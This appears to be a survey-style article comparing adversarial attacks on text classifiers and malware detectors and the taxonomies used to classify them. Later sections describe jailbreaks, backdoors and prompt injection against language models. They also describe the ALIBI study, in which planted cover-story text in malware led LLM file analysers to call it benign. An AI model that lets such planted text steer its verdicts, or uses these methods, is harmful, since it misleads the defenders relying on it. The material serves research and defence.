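# Classifying and Benchmarking Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers and Malware Detectors

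## Adversarial examples in text classifiers and malware detectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it, while preserving the meaning or function that matters. For example, a spammer might respell a few words so that an email gets past the filter but the recipient can still read the offer. Similarly, an attacker might modify a malicious Windows program so that a detector labels it harmless but it still does its damage when it runs. Researchers have studied such inputs since 2004, at first in spam filtering. Most of the attention came a decade later, when researchers found the same weakness in neural networks that recognise objects in photographs. Text and software differ from photographs in ways that make attacks on them harder to build and much harder to compare.

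### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or malicious or benign for a program. A training procedure fits the function to a large set of labelled examples. Nearly all classifiers compute a number before they choose a label. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) give the general form in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. For each class $i$, the classifier computes a real number $h_i(x)$ that measures how well $x$ fits that class, and it predicts the class with the highest number. With two classes, a single score is enough, and a decision threshold turns it into a label. A malware detector, for example, flags every program whose score reaches the threshold.

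The operator can change a detector's threshold after training. Lowering it catches more malware but also flags more harmless programs. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless files that a detector wrongly flags. At an FPR of 1%, a company that scans 100,000 harmless files gets 1,000 false alarms. A detector's catch rate therefore means little without its FPR. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), which ranks 30 Windows malware detectors, set the threshold to give a 1% FPR for the six models whose design allowed it. The other 24 classify many chunks or randomly altered copies of a file and take a majority vote, so they kept their own voting rules and the FPRs that resulted.

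The threshold also matters to the attacker, who only has to push the score across it. The same altered input can succeed at one threshold and fail at another. For example, Perspective, a service from Google and Jigsaw, scores online comments for toxicity. Hosseini and colleagues lowered its scores in 2017 by putting dots or spaces inside toxic words or by swapping letters, as Huq and Pervin (2020) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*. Whether a lower score lets a comment through depends on each website's threshold.

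### The formal definition

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, wrote a definition for text that carries over to programs almost unchanged. Let $F$ be the classifier and $x$ an input with true label $y$. For an attacker who is content with any wrong label, an altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example when

$$F(x) = y, \qquad F(x') \neq y, \qquad C_i(x, x') \text{ holds for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

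Each constraint $C_i$ is a yes-or-no test on $x$ and $x'$, such as whether $x'$ means the same as $x$, whether it is still grammatical, or whether the program still runs. In malware detection, usually the only error that counts is when a malicious program is classified as benign.

Not all papers require the first condition, that the classifier labels $x$ correctly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that some accept any $x'$ that the classifier labels differently from $x$. Taken literally, with two classes, this looser definition would count a change that corrects the classifier's mistake as a successful attack.

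Most of the disagreement between fields is about the constraints on the change. Image research usually has one constraint, $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, which keeps the distance between the two images under a small bound, on the assumption that a small change cannot alter what the picture shows. Huq and Pervin apply this to text and ask for a change too slight for the human eye. That requirement is hard to defend because, as Morris and colleagues point out, two different strings of text are never entirely indistinguishable. For malware, Carlini and colleagues hold that the change may not need to be small, provided that the program keeps its malicious behaviour. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026), which deals with Windows malware, still uses the image notation $x' = x + \delta$, but defines $\delta$ as a sequence of edits and requires the result to be a working program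 with its original payload.

Huq and Pervin reproduce an example from Alzantot and colleagues (2018) that illustrates this definition. A sentiment classifier rated a film review negative with 78.0% confidence. The review complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot". The attack changed the description of the acting and plot to "horrific" and replaced "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier then rated the review positive with 59.8% confidence, although any human reader would still see it as negative.

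Malware that evades a detector need not be an adversarial example in this sense. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 3.2 million files, includes 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged at first. These files evaded detection, but the dataset does not provide an unaltered original $x$ to compare each one with.

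The definition also assumes that $F$ is already trained. An attack that alters the inputs to a trained model is an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that training produces a flawed $F$. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a history of the field, dates the earliest poisoning attacks to between 2006 and 2010. In one of them, Nelson and colleagues planted spam containing words typical of legitimate email, and the filter trained on it began to mark legitimate email as spam. *Wild Patterns* also counts Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay as a case of poisoning. Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours because it had started to post racist comments. Poisoning takes much more computation to simulate than evasion, because a gradient-based attack has to retrain the classifier repeatedly as it adjusts the planted data. The discussion below is mainly about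 evasion.

### What the classifiers read

Most text classifiers in this literature are sentiment classifiers, which label reviews from sites such as IMDB, Yelp or Rotten Tomatoes; spam filters, which sort email (often from the Enron collection); or abuse classifiers such as Perspective, which rate comments. They all take a string of characters, split it into words or smaller pieces, and convert the pieces into numbers.

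Malware detectors vary more in their input. The oldest kind compares a file with a database of signatures of known malware, so it can detect only malware that someone has already collected (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*). Machine-learning detectors are meant to generalise to new malware. They need numerical input, which comes from the file itself or from watching the program run.

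Static features are those that can be extracted from a file without running it. For Windows programs, which use the Portable Executable (PE) format, they include the raw bytes, readable strings such as web addresses, and the header that guides Windows in loading the file. The current EMBER feature set, which Joyce and colleagues released with their data, turns each Windows file into a vector of 2,568 numbers. Some of these count suspicious strings, others describe the digital signature, and 88 record parsing errors and warnings. MalConv, a neural network that many attack papers target, takes the raw bytes as input instead. Drebin, the usual example for Android apps, uses a long vector of ones and zeros to record which hardware, permissions, system functions and network addresses an app refers to (Park and Yener, 2020, *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*).

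Behavioural features, which most papers call dynamic, come from running the program in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no harm. The sandbox logs the files the program creates or deletes, its changes to the Windows registry, its network connections and its use of processor and memory. Analysts can collect some features, such as calls to system functions, either by reading the program's code or by recording them as it runs.

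This distinction determines which changes can work. Biggio and Roli give the example of an attacker who adds code that never executes, which alters the static features but has no effect on a detector that monitors behaviour. The choice of features also matters a great deal among static detectors. In tests by Ponte and colleagues, a decision-tree model trained on EMBER features and a MalConv network both had an F1 score of 0.99, a measure of accuracy that balances missed malware against false alarms. On a robustness scale from 0 to 1, which summarises how much altered malware a detector still catches as the alterations grow, the decision-tree model scored 0.80 and MalConv scored 0.18.

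### Feature space and problem space

The feature space is the set of numerical vectors that a classifier can take as input. Each point in it is one vector, such as a list of 2,568 numbers or one of Drebin's rows of ones and zeros.

The problem space is the set of real objects that the vectors describe, such as programs, apps, emails and reviews. An attacker needs an object from this space to do harm, since nobody can run a vector or send one to a victim.

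A feature mapping $\varphi$ maps each object in the problem space to the feature space, and the whole classifier is $F(x) = g(\varphi(x))$, where $g$ is the trained part. For images, $\varphi$ hardly matters because a picture is already a grid of numbers, which makes the standard attack easy. The attacker computes the gradient of the score, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would favour the wrong class, and shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. As long as each value stays between 0 and 255, the result is still a picture, and it looks the same to a human. Ling and colleagues show an image of a Persian cat that a network labels a lionfish with 99.8% probability after such an attack.

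Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so an attacker has to replace one word with another. A small replacement can be enough to fool the classifier. Morris et al. found a review that told readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and the classifier switched from negative to positive when "film" became "films". But a replacement can also change the meaning of the sentence. Morris et al. ran TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms, on a favourable review that promised a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier labelled the new review negative. That label is arguably correct, so the attack exposed no error in the classifier.

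Program bytes, like pixels, have values between 0 and 255, but nearby values can have very different meanings. In the machine code of ordinary Intel processors, byte 116 begins an instruction to jump if two values are equal, and byte 117 begins one to jump if they are not. Park and Yener note that changing even one byte in a program's code may alter a function's arguments or leave an invalid instruction, so that the program no longer works.

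An attacker can run the image attack in feature space, where everything is a number, but usually cannot translate the result back into a program, because $\varphi$ has no inverse. Many programs share one vector, and many vectors belong to no program. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), a study of Android malware, calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Ling and colleagues point out that even if the classifier labels an altered vector benign, the nearest program that anyone can build may have a somewhat different vector, which the detector still flags. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned differences side-effect features. They arise because adding one element to a real app tends to bring other elements with it. An attack that only alters the vector shows that $g$ is fragile but does not produce malware that evades detection.

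### From spam filters to deep networks

The first adversarial examples were emails written to evade linear spam filters, which Dalvi and colleagues studied in 2004 and Lowd and Meek in 2005. A linear filter assigns each word $j$ a weight $w_j$, adds up the weights of the words that occur in a message, and marks the message as spam if the sum is high enough. "Bad" words, typical of spam, raise the sum, and "good" words lower it. An attacker who knows or guesses the weights can disguise a few bad words or add a few good ones, starting with those whose weights are largest in magnitude, and still keep the message readable. Biggio and Roli report that defenders responded with filters whose weights were more even, so that a spammer had to change more words.

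From 2005, spammers evaded deployed text filters by putting their text inside attached images, where the filters could not read it. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, similar to the noise in the CAPTCHA puzzles that keep bots off websites.

Nonlinear classifiers can be evaded, though for a time it seemed they might be safe. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded with only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suggested that the classifier's complexity made it robust. But the strategy was suited to linear models, so the result did not show whether the detector could resist a better attack. The same year, Biggio and colleagues evaded nonlinear classifiers by following their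 gradients directly, even when the attacker had only a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real target. Šrndić and Laskov used that method in 2014 to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon in 2014 while studying what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change that would alter a label and expected it to be visible, but it was almost imperceptible. Many papers date the whole field to that year because of the surge of work that followed, a mistake that Biggio and Roli set out to correct. There is similar confusion about who first made adversarial examples for text. Huq and Pervin name Papernot and colleagues (2016), which can be true only for deep networks, since the spam work came twelve years earlier. The 2016 attack also chose replacement words at random, so the altered sentences lost both their meaning and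 their grammar.

Malware remained a small part of the new literature. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning in the six years before 2019. About 40 dealt with malware, and many of those worked only in feature space. Their own attack altered real Android apps. On a dataset of 170,000 apps, it evaded both Drebin and a version of Drebin hardened against such attacks, taking a few minutes per app on average. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) published an extended version of the paper in a journal under the same title. By 2026, the attacks in *EXE-Bench* all operated on actual Windows programs.

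## How surveys sort attacks, and where their schemes disagree

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject published between 2021 and July 2024. Surveys sort this literature in one of two ways. Some start with the type of data, giving images, text and malware a chapter each and dividing each chapter to suit its material. Others start with the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and use it to describe attacks on every type of data. The choice matters when comparing a text attack with a malware attack, because both need to be described in the same terms.

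### One tree for each type of data

A survey published in 2021 covers images, text and malware side by side and draws a separate classification tree for each. The image tree in this three-domain survey has three branches: white-box, black-box and physical. The text tree makes four divisions at once:

- access to the model (white-box or black-box)
- effect (one particular wrong label, or any wrong label)
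- granularity, meaning the size of the unit that the attack changes (characters, words or sentences)
- strategy (methods adapted from image attacks, methods that first score how much each word matters, methods that solve an optimisation problem, and methods that train a neural network to produce the altered text)

The malware tree has two branches, attacks on the training data and attacks on the neural network model.

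Each tree makes sense by itself, but a reader can't look up a type of attack across all three. Only the malware tree has a branch for poisoning attacks, and only the text tree has one for attacks that aim at a particular label. The image and text trees have a branch for white-box attacks, but the malware tree doesn't. The survey's prose does divide malware attacks into white-box, grey-box and black-box, but grey-box has no counterpart in the other two trees. The survey's chapter on defences avoids these problems because it uses the same four groups for all three types of data. It sorts defences by whether they counter evasion, poisoning, backdoors or model theft.

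The "physical" branch has a different fault. The survey defines physical attackers as people who do not understand the model's structure and have only weak control over the input, which would put them one step below black-box attackers. But "physical" describes how the altered input reaches the classifier, not how much the attacker knows, so an attack can be both physical and white-box. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames that, when seen through a camera, made face-recognition systems miss the wearer or take the wearer for somebody else. Vassilev and colleagues list that attack under white-box evasion, where the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters.

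### The same questions for every attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) describes each attack by seven characteristics, arranged roughly in the order an attack unfolds.

| Stage | Characteristic | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Attacker's knowledge | Black-box, grey-box, white-box, or "transparent-box", which adds knowledge of the defences |
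| Before the attack | Access to the training set | None, read, add, modify |
| The attack | Goal | Confidentiality (such as copying the model), integrity (wrong outputs), availability (an unusable system) |
| The attack | Phase | Training, or inference (use of the trained model) |
| The attack | Targeting | Any wrong label, a chosen label, or only inputs that carry a trigger |
| The change | Altered features | A kind of feature in a kind of file |
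| The result | Output | A feature vector, or a working sample ("end-to-end") |

Rosenberg and colleagues extended an older general taxonomy to cover security. They record altered features as a pair because a readable string inside a Windows program can be harder to change than a word in an email, even though both are strings. The output entry distinguishes feature space from problem space. By that test, most of the attacks they reviewed on detectors of abnormal network traffic are hypothetical, because they alter traffic statistics and the papers do not show how to make packets that would produce those statistics. The spectacle frames also fit this taxonomy, as an end-to-end attack whose output is a physical object.

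Some attacks are hard to classify even with seven characteristics. For example, some detectors keep learning while in use, so a successful evasion also trains the detector to treat such traffic as legitimate, which is a kind of poisoning. Rosenberg and colleagues classify these as inference-phase attacks, reasoning that the poisoning is usually a by-product and works only if the evasion does.

They also organize their chapters by domain, starting with malware detection, and apply the seven characteristics within each one. So the order of the questions matters less than it first appears, as long as the questions stay the same across chapters.

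NIST's taxonomy has a wider scope. In the first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) merged the classifications from more than a dozen earlier papers under three headings: attacks, defences and consequences. They describe an attack by its target, its technique and the attacker's knowledge. The target is a stage of the system, from the physical sensors through the digital input to the model. NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 in favour of a new document, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) published in final form as *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The 2025 edition replaced that one, although NIST's web page for the 2024 edition doesn't mention a successor.

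The 2025 edition separates predictive AI, which includes classifiers, from generative AI. For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal (violating availability, integrity or privacy), capabilities and knowledge. They list six capabilities, including control of the training data, control of the inputs at test time, and the ability to query the model. The goal and capabilities together determine the class of attack. An attacker who wants wrong outputs and controls only the test inputs is attempting evasion. An attacker who also controls the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that causes the model to mislabel any input containing it.

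Vassilev and colleagues state that this classification is independent of the type of data, though they list the common types as images, text, audio, video, tables and "cybersecurity". They concede in a footnote that cybersecurity data may combine several types. This point deserves more prominence, because text is a form of data, whereas malware is defined by its purpose and usually contains some text. An attack that works through the text inside a program will be hard to place in any scheme that treats text and malware as separate categories.

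### Sorting by goal

Models that accept several types of data make the difficulty general. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, surveyed attacks on language models that take images, audio or video as well as text. They decided against sorting by type of data because the same attack can span several types, so that such a scheme would split related attacks. They sort by the attacker's primary goal instead, into four families:

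- integrity attacks, which make the model's answers wrong
- safety attacks or "jailbreaks", which get it to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse
- control attacks, which make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's
- poisoning and backdoor attacks, which corrupt it during training

Their counts also support the decision. Of the 65 works whose experiments they tabulate, 58 involve images or video, so dividing by type of data would have put nearly all of them in one class. Dividing by goal gives 20 works on integrity, 21 on safety, 14 on control and 11 on training. The total is 66 because one paper, by Tao and colleagues, belongs to two families: it plants a backdoor during training in order to jailbreak the model afterwards. This overlap shows a flaw in the scheme. Three of the families are goals, but the fourth, training, is a stage at which an attacker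 can pursue any of them. Jain and colleagues still use the type of data at a lower level, where they divide jailbreaks into those that work through a single type, those that combine types, and universal triggers.

They record the attacker's knowledge separately from the goal. Of the 65 works, 36 are black-box, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, and the other 9 cover more than one level. A poisoning attack by Xu and colleagues (2024) appears at all three levels in their chart of goals against knowledge. Knowledge is therefore a condition of an experiment, and researchers can run the same attack under several conditions. That attack would have to appear three times in a tree that branches on knowledge first, as the three-domain survey's image tree does.

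### Three attacks in five schemes

Three well-known attacks show how far the schemes differ in practice. For text, Papernot and colleagues (2016) replaced words in reviews until a classifier changed its label. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the attack as using the gradient to pick the dictionary word closest to the direction in which the current label loses probability. For malware, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) attacked the PDF detector PDFRATE by either following the gradient of a surrogate model or adding features that made a malicious file resemble a harmless one. The third attack used printed spectacle frames against an image classifier.

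Some placements in the table come directly from the surveys. For example, Rosenberg and colleagues call the PDF attack grey-box. The rest come from applying each scheme's definitions to attacks that its survey may not discuss.

| Scheme | Text: words replaced in reviews | Malware: altered PDF files | Image: printed spectacle frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-domain survey | White-box; any wrong label; word level; method adapted from images | Attack on the model | Physical |
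| Rosenberg and colleagues (six of the seven characteristics) | Integrity; white-box; inference; any wrong label; words in a review; actual text | Integrity; grey-box; inference; "benign" label; structure of a PDF; working PDF | Integrity; white-box; inference; any wrong identity or a chosen one; pixels of a face; physical object |
| Tabassi and colleagues | Digital input; evasion; white-box; misclassification | Digital input; evasion; grey-box; misclassification | Physical input; evasion; white-box; misclassification, targeted or not |
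| Vassilev and colleagues | Predictive AI; integrity; evasion; white-box | Predictive AI; integrity; evasion; grey-box | Predictive AI; integrity; evasion; white-box, physically realisable |
| Jain and colleagues (extended beyond multimodal models) | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |

The three entries in the top row have no terms in common, so they can't be compared. In the bottom row, all three entries are identical. The 2025 NIST entries are nearly so, differing only in the attacker's knowledge and in the note that the frames exist in the physical world. Only the Rosenberg row applies the same questions to all three attacks and has enough different answers to show how they differ.

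However, surveys that use the same term may define it differently. Zeroth-order optimisation is an attack that estimates the gradient by submitting slightly different inputs and comparing the scores returned. Rosenberg and colleagues class it as grey-box because the attacker sees confidence scores and not just labels, while Vassilev and colleagues class it as black-box because the attacker sees nothing inside the model. Adding up the "black-box" attacks in the two surveys would therefore combine categories with different definitions.

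### A program that carries a cover story

Unlike the three attacks in the table, an attack from September 2026 does not fit neatly into one domain. Some security teams now give a language model a summary of a suspicious file, including the readable strings found inside it, and ask whether the file is malicious. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) added text to malicious programs that presented them as legitimate security products, without changing the executable code. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 35 of the 50 Windows samples malicious before the change, and labelled 30 of those 35 benign after it.

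GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted the attack better. Neither labelled any of the 35 files benign, although GPT gave 71.4% of them a verdict milder than "malicious" and Claude gave 42.9% such a verdict. Those percentages may overstate the attack's effect, because Choi and colleagues selected the files by Gemini's original verdicts, and GPT or Claude may not have labelled all of them malicious before the attack. The attack also worked less well on 40 Linux programs, of which Gemini labelled 16 benign. Choi and colleagues think this is because the cover story suited those programs less. They argue that the altered malware must still function because they did not touch its code, but they did not run the programs to check.

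ALIBI fits in two places in the three-domain survey, which does not link them. It is a text attack because it works through the meaning of its words, and also a malware attack because its input is a program that has to keep working. In the text tree, it would be a black-box, sentence-level attack that aims at a chosen label, though none of the four strategies covers telling a false story. In the malware tree, it would be an attack on the model.

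The NIST scheme first separates attacks on predictive AI from attacks on generative AI, but ALIBI fits both categories because its target is a generative language model used as a classifier, a use that Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge. ALIBI is black-box evasion if the target is treated as predictive, and indirect prompt injection if it is treated as generative. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that the model will later read. Choi and colleagues accept that term only as a description of how the text reaches the model. Injected text normally gives the model an order, such as to ignore its instructions, and when they planted such orders in the same 35 files, Gemini labelled none of the files benign.

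Jain and colleagues sort attacks by goal, but both the cover story and the planted order would fall outside their survey, since the analyser reads only text. If their families did apply, a planted order would be a control attack, and ALIBI's cover story would be an integrity attack, because the model follows its proper instructions and still reaches a wrong answer. Both attackers want a verdict of "benign", so the families distinguish attacks by which part of the model's behaviour fails rather than by goal.

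The seven characteristics describe ALIBI best. It is an integrity attack at inference time, with no access to the training set, which alters strings and metadata in a program file and produces a complete program. The other two characteristics, the attacker's knowledge and targeting, are harder to assign. Choi and colleagues call the attack black-box, but the analyser returns a confidence score, which Rosenberg and colleagues would count as grey-box knowledge if the attacker used it. On targeting, Rosenberg and colleagues observe that "any wrong label" and "a chosen label" are equivalent for most security classifiers, which have only two labels. This analyser has four: benign, unknown, suspicious and malicious. Choi and colleagues therefore report a strict success rate, which counts only changes to "benign", and a soft one, which counts any verdict below "malicious". For GPT the strict rate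 is 0% and the soft rate is 71.4%. A reader comparing ALIBI with an attack on a two-label detector has to decide which rate to use.

In a side result, Microsoft's Windows Defender detected 39 of the original Windows files but missed 10 of them after the alteration. Defender does not interpret the story, and Choi and colleagues attribute the misses to the additions themselves, which disturb the file-level features that Defender matches against. The same altered file is thus a text attack on Gemini and an ordinary malware attack on Defender. Its domain depends on what the target reads, so a classification by type of data is incomplete if it records only the kind of file.

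### Finding, comparing and assessing

People use these schemes for at least three jobs, and no single scheme is best at all of them. Sorting by type of data works very well for finding research. The three-domain survey lists typical text attacks in one table and text datasets in another, so a newcomer can find both without first choosing a threat model. The drawback is that an attack like ALIBI has to appear in two chapters. The NIST scheme suits a reader who already knows the class of attack, since Vassilev and colleagues give each class an identifying number and discuss its mitigations alongside it. Jain and colleagues' families are useful for attacks on multimodal models because they group related work that a division into images and audio would separate.

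For comparing work, the scheme of Rosenberg and colleagues is the most useful, partly because they go beyond classification and mark each attack with a plus or a minus on five points:

- whether the attacker needs only a reasonable amount of knowledge (white-box attacks get a minus)
- whether the attack produces a working sample
- whether it succeeds more than 90% of the time
- whether the dataset represents current threats
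- whether the target uses features like those in real security products

These marks quickly show why two attacks with similar success rates may not be equally worrying, but the 90% cutoff is crude. ALIBI's best result in its main test, 30 of 35 (85.7%), would get a minus, even though an attack that gets that many malicious files labelled benign is a danger to anyone who relies on that analyser. The scheme also applies the same cutoff to rates from different datasets and targets, which are not on the same scale. A fair comparison between two attacks requires matching characteristics, but those alone are not enough.

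A risk assessment has to cover what happens to the defender, which a list of attacks doesn't show. Tabassi and colleagues therefore organised their draft under three headings that correspond to the threats, vulnerabilities and impacts of a standard risk assessment. They separate consequences from the attacker's intent because the outcome also depends on the defences. ALIBI's results support this separation. When Choi and colleagues repeated the test on Gemini, it labelled 29 of the 35 files benign, but only 15 when the prompt told it to distrust claims found inside a file. The draft also lists reduced confidence as a consequence, which fits GPT's results. For files that GPT continued to label malicious, its stated confidence fell by an average of 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. For risk assessment, the withdrawn draft is arguably better organised than the edition in force, which classifies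 attacks by what the attacker wants to violate.

Neither edition gives the likelihood of an attack, and Tabassi and colleagues expressly decline to estimate it. Estimating it requires observing real attackers, whose methods may not match researchers' categories. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake web pages built to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring the images, not by using optimisation.

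## What the attacker knows and what the attacker wants

Researchers define white-box, grey-box and black-box so differently that readers can't tell from the term alone what an attacker had to work with. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined 88 papers on attacks and defences, published between 2019 and 2021 at the four leading security conferences, and found conflicting definitions. For Co and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data. Shan and colleagues' white-box attacker lacks the training data, and Hui and colleagues call an attacker with the same knowledge grey-box. Co and colleagues' black-box attacker has no data for building a surrogate model, while Xiao and colleagues ran their black-box attacks on models trained on the same data as those in their white-box tests.

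It is also often unclear whether the box contains only the model or the whole system the attacker faces. For example, researchers may grant the attacker full knowledge of a classifier without saying what the attacker knows about the software that prepares its input. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore advise dropping the box terms and stating whether the attacker's knowledge of each part of the system is perfect, limited or zero. Comparing attacks requires more detailed categories, because "limited" could mean anything from a few scores to nearly the whole model.

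### What each kind of access makes possible

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Compute gradients and follow them (if the model has gradients) |
| Scores | Try changes and keep those that move the score the right way |
| Labels only | Try changes and learn only whether each attempt worked |
| Training data, or similar data | Train a surrogate and attack that instead |
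| Feature set | Build a surrogate that reads the same features, and predict which changes the target will register |
| A number of queries | Repeat the search that many times, or collect labels for training a surrogate |

An attacker who has the parameters of a neural network can compute the gradient of its score for all features at once, with a single backward pass through the network. The attacker then repeats the step

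$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha \nabla s(x_t)$$

until the score falls below the threshold. Here $s$ is the score for "malicious", or for the current label of a text, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. According to *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), which deals with Windows malware, gradients are useful even with hand-designed features, provided that the attacker can make the corresponding changes to an actual file. However, some models have no useful gradient. A decision tree's score stays flat and then jumps when a feature crosses some value, so even someone with a copy of the whole tree has no slope to follow.

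An attacker who receives only scores can turn to zeroth-order optimisation, which in its simplest form nudges one feature at a time:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{s(x + h e_i) - s(x)}{h}$$

Here $h$ is a small amount and $e_i$ is the vector that changes only feature $i$. For a network that takes the 2,568-number EMBER vector as input, one step requires 2,569 queries, one for the original and one for each feature. This method also assumes that the attacker can change one feature without changing the others, which is seldom true of programs. Later image attacks use fewer queries by slightly changing many features at once in random directions.

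Other attacks don't use gradients. The attacker makes a random change, checks the score, and keeps the change if the score has improved. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker cannot see inside the model. They report that efficient versions of this random search do best when the size of the change has a fixed limit. Score-guided search also suits malware. In *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) describe a version that edits a file step by step, using the detector's response and a test of whether the file still does what the original did. The attacker edits real files throughout, so they don't have to translate a vector back into a program.

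An attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether a failed attempt came close, because a two-class detector returns "malicious" either way. Image researchers often work around this by starting with a picture that already has the wanted label and moving it towards the original for as long as the label holds. This is harder with software because there is usually no working program halfway between two programs, though some malware attacks, such as REPLICANT, do use labels alone. Attacks can succeed much less often without scores. On images, Suya and colleagues reported that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time with 10,000 queries, while attacks with full scores succeeded almost every time.

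### Attacks through a surrogate

An attacker who gets no feedback from the target can still attempt a transfer attack. The attacker collects data like the target's training data, trains a surrogate model on it, runs a gradient attack on the surrogate, and uses the results against the target, hoping that both models make the same mistakes. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who cannot query the victim's detector.

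Success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Li and colleagues conclude that knowing the target's feature set is critical to attacking malware detectors, and recommend that defenders keep it secret, for instance by randomising it. For images, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) found that knowledge of the training data or training process can largely make up for knowing nothing about the model. With that knowledge, transfer attacks were almost as potent as attacks with access to the model. Real attackers are more likely to have plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, but Suya and colleagues found no attack in their survey that assumed this.

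How long a transfer attack runs can also affect its success against the target. In tests by Suya and colleagues, attacks fooled the surrogate almost every time after very few steps, when success against the target was still low. The success rate of one attack, MIDI-FGSM, rose from under 20% to nearly 80% on the target when it ran for more than the customary 40 steps. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM when both ran for the same number of steps, but better when both ran for the same time, because its steps took about half as long. Papers that fix the number of steps may therefore rank attacks in the wrong order for an attacker who has time to run more.

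Surrogates also help attackers who can query the target, so comparing an attack that uses them with one that doesn't can be unfair. Tashiro and colleagues compared their attack ODS-RGF, which uses surrogates, with the Square Attack, a random search that does not. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average and the Square Attack 2,317, but the difference came from ODS-RGF's access to surrogates. Suya and colleagues showed this by giving the Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first tried adversarial examples made on the surrogates, and ran the Square Attack only on the images for which those failed. This combination succeeded every time with an average of 117 queries, while ODS-RGF succeeded 97.7% of the time.

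### Query budgets

Attackers may have to limit their queries because a service caps the rate, charges a fee, or detects suspicious activity. Results can also be delayed. With the commercial phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, an attacker can see the output only by subscribing to the product, visiting the phishing page, and waiting for the page to appear on a blocklist. An attack that needs 10,000 immediate scores would not work against this detector, even if it had a high success rate in the laboratory.

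Query counts are a poor measure of how much work an attack takes. In a 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Each detector returned a probability. Four teams evaded every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries, and the organisers ranked them in that order. But Apruzzese and colleagues found that the team with 608 queries was one person who finished in 12 days, while the winners were two specialists who finished on day 42. The team with 9,982 queries probably automated the work and put little human effort into it. Elapsed days are also an imperfect measure, because the winners deliberately waited to see how the others did.

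Budgets matter even for attackers who have the parameters and can run the model on their own machines. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for gradient attacks on images, criticises papers that compare a new attack with older ones after giving them different numbers of calls to the model. A call either runs the model or computes its gradient. An attack that gets more calls has an advantage unrelated to its design.

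### Why some attackers cannot be ranked

Li and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge of a malware detector by five numbers:

- $a_1$, the share of the detector's training files that the attacker has
- $a_2$, whether the attacker knows the defence in use (0 or 1)
- $a_3$, the share of the feature set that the attacker knows
- $a_4$, how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm, including its parameters and settings (from 0 to 1)
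- $a_5$, whether the attacker can query the detector without limit (0 or 1)

A black-box attacker is $(0,0,0,0,0)$ and a white-box attacker is $(1,1,1,1,1)$. Any other attacker is grey-box. Attacker $a$ knows at least as much as attacker $b$ if $a_i \geq b_i$ for all five numbers. This is a partial order, so some pairs of attackers cannot be ranked.

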